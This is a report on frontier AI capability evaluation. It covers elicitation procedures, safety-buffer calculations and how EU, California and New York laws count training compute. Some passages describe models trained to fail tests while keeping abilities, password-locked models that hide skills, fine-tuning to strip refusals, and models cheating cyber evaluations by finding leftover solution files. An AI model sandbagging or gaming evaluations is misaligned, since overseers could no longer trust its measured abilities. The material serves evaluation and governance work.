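A model can improve greatly within one stage, though, and reinforcement learning is the most likely cause. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's eventual aim is a safety case, which is a complete argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but the paper concedes that rigorous ones will be harder to make for AI because each new level of ability brings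 unexpected behaviour.

This adds a check to the part of training that Anthropic's 4× rule measured least accurately. For a run that lasts months, a company would also need to decide how often to update the documentation. It could reasonably base the schedule on elapsed time or on the compute used since the last update, so a numerical trigger might still be useful within a system of reviews.

OpenAI has also proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary produced partly with AI, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed level. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki proposed, would be one of several ways to decide when a model has reached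 a level, but OpenAI has not specified the level.

A shared level would avoid some of the problems with a ratio. It would not depend on which model a company tested last, so a company couldn't avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Two companies could also compare their results directly if they used the same text and corrected for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A level set in perplexity alone would miss gains from post-training, as Anthropic's measure does, so the other measures would have to detect them.

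## Allowing for later enhancements when a model is tested

A test measures what a model can do with the techniques that the testers have at the time. The model's parameters, or weights, may stay in use for years while people find better prompts, scaffolds and training methods, and while long inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, anyone who tested GPT-4o for dangerous abilities in the summer of 2024 was testing weights that reasoning training would soon improve about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

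Testers can allow for later enhancements in three ways. They can test the model with the strongest enhancements available, which leaves fewer gains for others to find. They can leave a safety buffer by raising the alarm at a score below the level they consider dangerous. They can also test again as techniques improve, but a new test helps only if someone can still restrict the model when the result is bad.

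### Testing with the best available enhancements

METR (2024) gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for enhancing a model before testing it. People who steal or download the weights can fine-tune them. The users of a public model will together try far more prompts and tools than a test team can. And a developer could train a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to conceal if the testers work to bring that ability out.

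METR labelled the guidelines version 0.1 and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it had not yet run a full evaluation by them. Two government-backed guides have followed. The UK institute's checklist, which AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises, dates from July 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from a group with ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It covers automated tests of models and refers readers to METR's 2024 protocol, among other sources, for tests of agents. The three sets of advice fit together into one procedure:

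1. Divide the tasks into separate groups. The International Network suggests 2 to 5 tasks to explore by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.
2. Measure a baseline, and run a small pilot to catch faults.
3. Fine-tune the model on related tasks, at least until it follows instructions, uses tools properly and keeps pursuing a goal. The training data must not contain solutions to the test tasks.
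4. Remove refusals. A model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write one, and METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to be enough. Testers should record whether safeguards were on and how they tried to get round them.
5. Choose the tools and scaffold. METR's minimum is step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, testers should use the strongest.
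6. Set a large inference budget.
7. Improve the setup on the tuning tasks only, by finding the commonest causes of failure, fixing them and trying again. METR lets testers stop after the five largest causes if new ones keep appearing.
8. Run the final tasks, and report the score along with the settings tried and how performance changed with effort.

Keeping the final tasks separate prevents testers from adjusting a prompt to suit them, but it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. With 100 tasks in total, about 25 remain, and the score of a model that succeeds half the time would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Running each task several times reduces the error from variation between attempts, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the group. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of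 tasks is usually what matters.

The hard part of tuning is deciding which failures to correct. METR calls a failure spurious if it has a simple fix that works on nearly every task. Examples are refusals, crashes, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. In the final test, testers correct every spurious failure and leave the real ones. They can also correct trade-offs, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them during tuning and accept the failures that remain.

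Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 final tasks, refuses 12, fails 8 because of software faults and fails the other 40 through poor reasoning. Its raw score is 40%. METR lets testers count the 20 spurious failures (the refusals and software faults) as successes, which gives 60%, or fix the cause and run those tasks again. If the agent then does as well as it did on the other 80, it solves 10 of the 20 and scores 50%. Counting them as successes is quicker and more cautious. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overstate capability if testers wrongly excuse a real failure, or understate it if they miss a fixable weakness that never shows up as a distinct kind of failure.

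### Choosing a budget and checking the result

In an example protocol published with the guidelines, METR (2024) recommends an inference budget for each attempt of at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need. For a 20-hour job at $100 an hour, the minimum would be $4,000. AISI's cyber attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so even budgets that look generous can be small by METR's rule.

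Another way to choose a budget is to raise it until performance stops improving. If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. METR suggests in a July 2026 note that a raw score is fine when spending more hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending.

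McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit, a cap on the number of actions or poor handling of long histories can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. In their experiments, splitting the budget among several separate attempts helped most on questions that needed no tools, and least on tasks where the agent worked in a persistent environment. They deliberately used simple methods that suit every benchmark, so a scaffold designed for one task might get better results.

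Reporting the whole curve helps because attackers have different budgets. The high-budget end indicates what a rich organisation could achieve, and the low-budget end indicates what a lone criminal could. AISI also considers differences in expertise, since some people could build a complicated system of cooperating agents and others could only type a question.

METR considers elicitation good enough if another team couldn't quickly and predictably do better. In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally has another team try. Testers can also practise on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If their methods don't recover the hidden ability, a low score on a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks an ability. METR also says that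 decisions to exclude or repeat a run should never lower the total score, because a company could otherwise use them to make a model look safer.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that finds a solution file left in the test environment has not shown that it can carry out the attack. The International Network advises testers to read transcripts and, where possible, turn off internet access. By reading transcripts, testers can also find some faults that make a model look less capable than it is, such as a misread instruction or a subtle refusal.

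### METR's GPT-4 experiment and later results

In early 2024, METR (2024) measured how much difference elicitation made to GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, building a simple website and answering research questions. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need.

METR first kept the scaffold simple and changed the model. The base model, which had no post-training, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points, a 95% interval) when given a worked example in its prompt. The version that OpenAI had released by June 2023 solved 30% (±6). METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points, about as much as its best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

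METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. This agent solved 38% (±6) of the tasks. The further gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about zero to 16 points. Both agents were tested on the same tasks, so the true interval may be narrower.

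Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent when running the same model. A tester who picks a standard scaffold can therefore underestimate a model's ability, as happened when GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model for basic agent work before they evaluate it. It also concluded, more tentatively, that it isn't easy to raise a model's ability dramatically after competent fine-tuning. METR noted that it had exaggerated the gains by choosing tasks of a difficulty that would show differences between these agents, and by spending only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may also have missed some gains, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. The study provides little evidence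 about dangerous skills, since question answering and reasoning made up about three-fifths of the weight, cybersecurity 2% and AI research 1%.

The tentative conclusion was reasonable about how much a small outside team could improve a model in 2024, but it was a poor guide to what a developer could add with a new method. Reasoning training arrived six months later and improved performance far more than better tools had for METR, although on a different base model.

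Newer models can also benefit from much larger inference budgets. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but in 2026 AISI found that the latest models were still improving on cyber tasks beyond 100 million tokens. A budget that was large enough for one generation can therefore be far too small for a later one, and perhaps even for the same weights with a scaffold that handles long histories better.

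Testing with a low token budget understates how fast models are improving, as well as their individual scores. For models released over the previous year, the length of cyber task that the best ones could complete grew about 60% faster when AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore predict that models will become dangerous later than they actually will. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a newer model isn't necessarily stronger at every dangerous task.

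### Calculating a safety buffer

Good elicitation can't include techniques that nobody has invented. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested in 2023 that developers bring in protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider hazardous. If a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and testers expect later enhancements to be worth a factor of G, the log-linear formula gives the size of the buffer:

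buffer = b × log₁₀ G

With a slope of 10 points and enhancements worth 6×, the buffer is 10 × log₁₀ 6 ≈ 7.8 points. If the testers consider a score of 60% dangerous, the alarm must be set at about 52.2%. A model that scores 55% today sets off the alarm because the expected enhancements would take it to nearly 63%.

Both inputs are uncertain. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At this slope, that range alone gives a buffer of 7 to 13 points. The table shows how the buffer changes with both inputs.

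| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Buffer for 3× | Buffer for 6× | Buffer for 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 15.6 | 26.0 |

The slope is most likely to be wrong on a hard test. A slope measured on weak models is probably too shallow for the range where models become dangerous, as with the plain PaLM models on MATH. If the true slope is 20 and the testers assumed 10, their 7.8 points cover enhancements worth only about 2.4×.

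The forecast also has to cover a period. Estimates of how fast post-training gains grow range from Anthropic's informal 3× a year to Lifland and colleagues' 10× a year. A 6× buffer would last about 20 months at 3× a year and 9 months at 10×. But gains arrive in jumps, so a single new method could use up the whole buffer in a month.

Differences between tasks cause a less obvious error. Suppose an enhancement has a compute multiplier of 1.2× for one skill and 30× for another. The geometric mean is 6×, but at a slope of 10 the first skill needs a buffer of 0.8 points and the second needs 14.8. A buffer based on the average would be far too small if the second skill is the dangerous one. The formula also can't cover a tool that makes a new task possible.

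Converting gains into compute can add errors. If researchers have measured an enhancement on the dangerous-ability test itself, and it added 8 points, the buffer for that enhancement is 8 points and no conversion is necessary. The compute figure is useful only for carrying a gain from one test to another, and the result then depends on the slopes of both tests. Minerva's gains in points were similar on two benchmarks, but they converted to compute-equivalent gains of 1,700 and 5. On a test with a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, those figures would give buffers of 32 points and 7 points.

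The buffer doesn't include the test's margin of error either. If a score has a margin of 6 points either way, as in METR's study, a model has to score below about 46% before testers can be confident that it is under an alarm threshold of 52.2%. If they can't be confident, METR's protocol requires them either to keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, with a correction for having stopped early, or to treat the model as above it.

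A buffer also shouldn't make up for a test that was too short. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At the steady rate AISI found, that is 5.4 points for each doubling of the token budget. An attacker would use up a 7.8-point buffer by giving the model about 5.5 million tokens, without any new technique. Testers can measure that gain directly, so they should include it in the score and keep the buffer for gains they can't yet measure.

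### A fixed margin or a lower bound

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety buffer that had to cover whatever a model could gain before the next round of tests. Those were due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months. On a test where scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, the fourfold increase adds 6.0 points, and three months of post-training gains at 3× a year add another 1.2. A 7.2-point buffer protects against a model crossing the threshold before its next test, but it doesn't cover several more years of work on weights the company no longer controls.

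OpenAI has a more general rule, which it kept in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, it treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It adds "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It says that, even without direct evidence, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

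The rule avoids false precision because no one has to estimate a slope, and it covers unexpected new scaffolds as well as predicted ones. Evidence from outside the test can also change the decision. OpenAI considers outside evaluations, the quality of the tests, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

But a lower bound can't show by itself that a model is safe. A model that scores 40% could still have a true ability above a danger level of 60%. OpenAI says some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which requires it to have a view of how far the true ability could lie above the score. The framework gives no general figure for that margin, so outsiders can see that OpenAI expects scores to understate ability but can't check how much it allows for this.

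A numerical buffer is easier to check but also easier to get wrong. Before testing, the company could state the slope, the forecast and the period covered, and later compare them with what happened. METR recommends this kind of follow-up in its guidelines, with testers measuring an agent's later performance against the projection. A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a minimum buffer and still treating a model as dangerous if other evidence left the question open.

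### False alarms and released weights

The main objection to buffers is that they cause false alarms. A model inside the buffer isn't dangerous yet and may never become so, but its developer has to pay for stronger security, restrict legitimate users or delay a release. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously after several false ones. If effective compute grows 35× a year, as Anthropic estimates, a 6× buffer triggers the alarm about six months before the developer's models would reach the danger level, which is a long time in a competitive industry.

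The burden of a false alarm depends on what the developer must do in response. METR wanted its protocol to avoid being overly conservative, and suggests that the right first response will often be to pause and build a better test before adding expensive protections against a risk that may not exist. This reduces the burden of a false alarm, but METR acknowledges that a company under pressure could design the new test to give the result it wants. METR therefore calls for independent experts to examine the changes.

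METR's protocol also included a simple test for clearing weaker models. If a model's horizon, roughly the length of task it can handle, was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using it, releasing it or scaling it up fourfold would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The best models are now well past one hour on at least some kinds of task, including AISI's cyber tasks, so their developers need a more detailed argument.

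The reply to the objection is that the two possible mistakes don't cost the same. Let p be the probability that a model will become dangerous through later enhancements, F the cost of acting unnecessarily, and M the harm from failing to act. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

The developer should act at a 10% probability of danger if missing the danger would be 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

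The harm from a missed danger depends on whether the developer can correct the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again when a new technique appears, and can add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. Its safety margin mainly has to cover improvements made before the next test. Once the weights have been published or stolen, the company can still warn people about what a later test finds, but it can't get the weights back. METR's protocol therefore ties the size of the adjustment to the decision being made, and says that a developer planning an open release has to consider the fine-tuning that others might do.

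On a test with a slope of 10, a developer needs a buffer of 2.4 points to cover six months of gains at 3× a year, and 14 points to cover three years. At 10× a year, the buffers are 5 and 30 points. The three-year estimates may be too high, because gains on one set of weights could slow down. Other developers will also train equally capable models more cheaply as methods improve, so the extra danger from one release shrinks with time. An open release therefore needs a buffer that covers only the enhancements expected before similar models are available anyway. Developers can correct a bad forecast at the next test only if they have kept control of the weights.

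## How laws count compute spent after pre-training

The European Union, California and New York all use a physical training compute threshold to define which models their laws cover. Each counts operations from post-training as well as pre-training, but none adjusts the total for how much the post-training improved the model.

### The EU's 10²⁵ threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Providers are the companies that put models on the market, and they must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties apply if a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this if the model's cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

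The Act's preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in the details. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. As a general rule, providers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities:

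| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Training a "parent" model that teaches this one |
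| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning appears to cover them. Generating the attempts took about a quarter of the operations in DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, so whether they are counted affects the total.

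The exclusion for parent models leaves a gap. Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on answers from another company's much larger model, and generating the answers takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold no matter how much compute it took to train the larger model.

Providers can estimate compute with the formula 6 × N × D or by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute used in large training runs grows about 4× a year, so a 30% error corresponds to roughly two months of growth.

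A provider should make its estimate before pre-training starts, and has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold. It must also keep counting compute after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later development as part of the same model. A model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider later added more than 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

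### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose.

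The fixed limit can be much stricter than the share. Suppose a company fine-tunes a 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 22% of the original compute, so the company doesn't become a provider. But if the original developer keeps its figure secret and the company can't estimate it, the same fine-tuning is six times the fixed limit. The company would then have to meet the requirements for models with systemic risk.

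The count is also narrower for models without systemic risk, because it includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Fine-tuning Orca, a small model that learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, took between 2% and 3% of its base model's training compute. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, GPT-4 would have needed about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP to write all the sample answers. Counting that compute too would raise the share to about 36%.

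The European Commission expects that a modification will change a model significantly if it uses a third of the original compute. That is reasonable, but much smaller modifications can also change a model significantly. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took only about 20% of its base model's pre-training compute. A company that did the same to someone else's model would stay below the limit. If the rule considers each modification separately, so would two companies that each added 20% in turn.

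The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026 and presented the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (September 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and it gives no counting method or margin of error.

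The law is also less clear than the EU rule about companies that modify someone else's model. The compute total includes the original training, but the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used". This suggests that a company doesn't become a frontier developer by adding a little fine-tuning to another company's model, though the wording could be read more strictly.

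SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

New York changed its law in 2026 to match California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute threshold, counting rule and revenue test, almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

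According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original New York law covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered any model derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, which means learning from a larger model's outputs. The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule. A model like Orca could have fallen under the original law if its teacher was a frontier model, but the amended law covers it only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

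### One model under three laws

Suppose one developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, applies 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, builds a scaffold and later fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10²⁵:

| Step | FLOP added | Running total | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
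| Scaffold with a 20× multiplier | 0 | 9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Further fine-tuning | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The model passes the EU threshold a sixth of the way through pre-training. It passes the other threshold only in the last step, which might barely improve the model. The scaffold adds nothing to either count, despite its 20× multiplier. If the developer had planned the whole sequence from the start, California's law would have applied when training began, because it also covers developers who intend to use that much compute.

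The figures are less exact than they look in the table. The EU allows a 30% error, so the true total after reinforcement learning could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to about 1.2 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American threshold.

### The case for counting only pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that laws count only the large pre-training run. They gave three reasons:

- Established scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so regulators have no empirical basis for a threshold that adds post-training.
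- Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% apart from one small robotics model, so including it would hardly change the total.
- Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. Measuring every version again, and perhaps repeating the reports and tests, would be a heavy burden.

To account for post-training, they proposed that regulators choose the threshold by looking at what finished systems such as ChatGPT can do, then lower it by about a factor of ten as a safety buffer for future enhancements. If regulators thought that models with 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training were dangerous with current post-training, they would set the threshold at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would also apply post-training enhancements when testing a model's capabilities.

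Reinforcement learning's share of compute has since grown far beyond what Heim and Koessler considered small, and in Cursor's Composer 1.5 it reportedly took more compute than pre-training. In the example above, counting only pre-training would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. Under such a count, a developer could also deliberately stay below the threshold by stopping pre-training at 9 × 10²⁵ and spending another 9 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning.

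Compute is also easier to measure for a large reinforcement learning run, because the developer plans the run in advance and has to track its chips anyway. The objection still holds for the many small fine-tuning jobs that customers do, but the EU's one-third rule already exempts most of those. A law could similarly let developers leave out their own modifications that use less than, for example, 1% of the total compute.

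The argument from scaling laws has held up better. Adding pre-training compute to reinforcement learning compute assumes that an operation adds the same capability in both. The large gains from small amounts of reasoning training contradict that assumption. Counting large reinforcement learning runs makes it harder for developers to avoid a threshold, but the total still doesn't accurately measure capability.

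### Why laws don't use effective compute

Effective compute would include the gains that a count of operations misses, but Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation. A law would have to specify a baseline model, a measure of performance, a stage of development and the prompting methods that testers may use. Researchers haven't agreed on these choices, and the results depend heavily on them. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, Minerva's 5-fold and 1,700-fold gains on two mathematics benchmarks would give an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ or 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Every threshold in these laws falls between these two figures, far below the higher one.

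A legal measure based on loss would miss most post-training gains, as OpenAI's perplexity figures do. A measure based on benchmarks would be easier to manipulate, because a company could choose favourable tests or train its model to score badly.

Developers also hold most of the necessary data. A regulator can check physical compute against a cloud provider's records without seeing the model's design, but to check effective compute, it might need details of the training methods or enough access to test the model. Publishing the figures could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors. Effective compute is also hard to know before training, when a developer needs to know whether a law applies. Heim and Koessler therefore consider it best suited to companies' internal use, such as deciding when to test a model.

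They suggest that a standard set of benchmarks could eventually make effective compute a broad indicator, like GDP per person for an economy, though an average across benchmarks would still hide gains in narrow areas.

### Revenue and training cost

Lawmakers have added tests of a developer's size or spending to compute thresholds, mainly to spare smaller companies. California and New York use annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's revenue test replaced an earlier compute-based definition of a large developer. A California State Assembly analysis lists an increase in that state's revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

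Revenue is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about a developer's model. A well-funded startup could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP while earning $100 million a year. It would have to publish the short transparency report, but the revenue test would exempt it from publishing the safety framework and the risk assessments, which are the most likely to reveal what post-training has added.

A test based on spending is more closely tied to the training itself. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, using what they called a rather optimistic price for chips. At that price, a model needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to meet both conditions.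 They also cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which would raise the figure to about 2.8 × 10²⁶ by 2026. A fixed cost test therefore exempts larger models over time, while better methods also make each operation more effective. It would also miss inexpensive gains from prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of fine-tuning.

### Updating the threshold

Regulators could lower a compute threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two to keep covering equally capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly fall, which includes post-training gains. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

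Heim and Koessler point out that lowering the threshold would subject more startups and universities to regulation, which would be expensive for them and for regulators. Regulators might raise the threshold if they learn that models above it pose little risk, or if society becomes better at handling the dangers. A threshold could also adjust automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would keep regulators focused on frontier models, but would release older models from oversight even if they were still dangerous.

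The EU can adjust its threshold most easily, because the Act lets the European Commission change it through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Physical compute meets these criteria better than effective compute. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations, since lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. New York's law provides for yearly reports that can recommend changes, but only from 2028.

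### Compute first, then capability tests

Heim and Koessler see compute thresholds only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and capability tests would then determine which safeguards it needs. Tests can capture the effects of fine-tuning, tools and longer inference, but they can't replace the filter because they are expensive, happen too late to determine duties before training, and can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

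The EU's system is close to this, because its threshold creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A provider can contest that with benchmark results or forecasts, but the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model with unusually effective post-training could therefore fall under the rules, although its provider would have no special duties until the Commission acted.

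California and New York have no such route. A model below 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model under either law, whatever it can do. California acknowledges in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous and require new legislation.

The laws also differ in what they require once they cover a model. The European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life, so their assessments should account for a scaffold with a 20× multiplier even though it adds no training compute. California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. A scaffold leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer could reasonably conclude that adding one doesn't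 require a new report.
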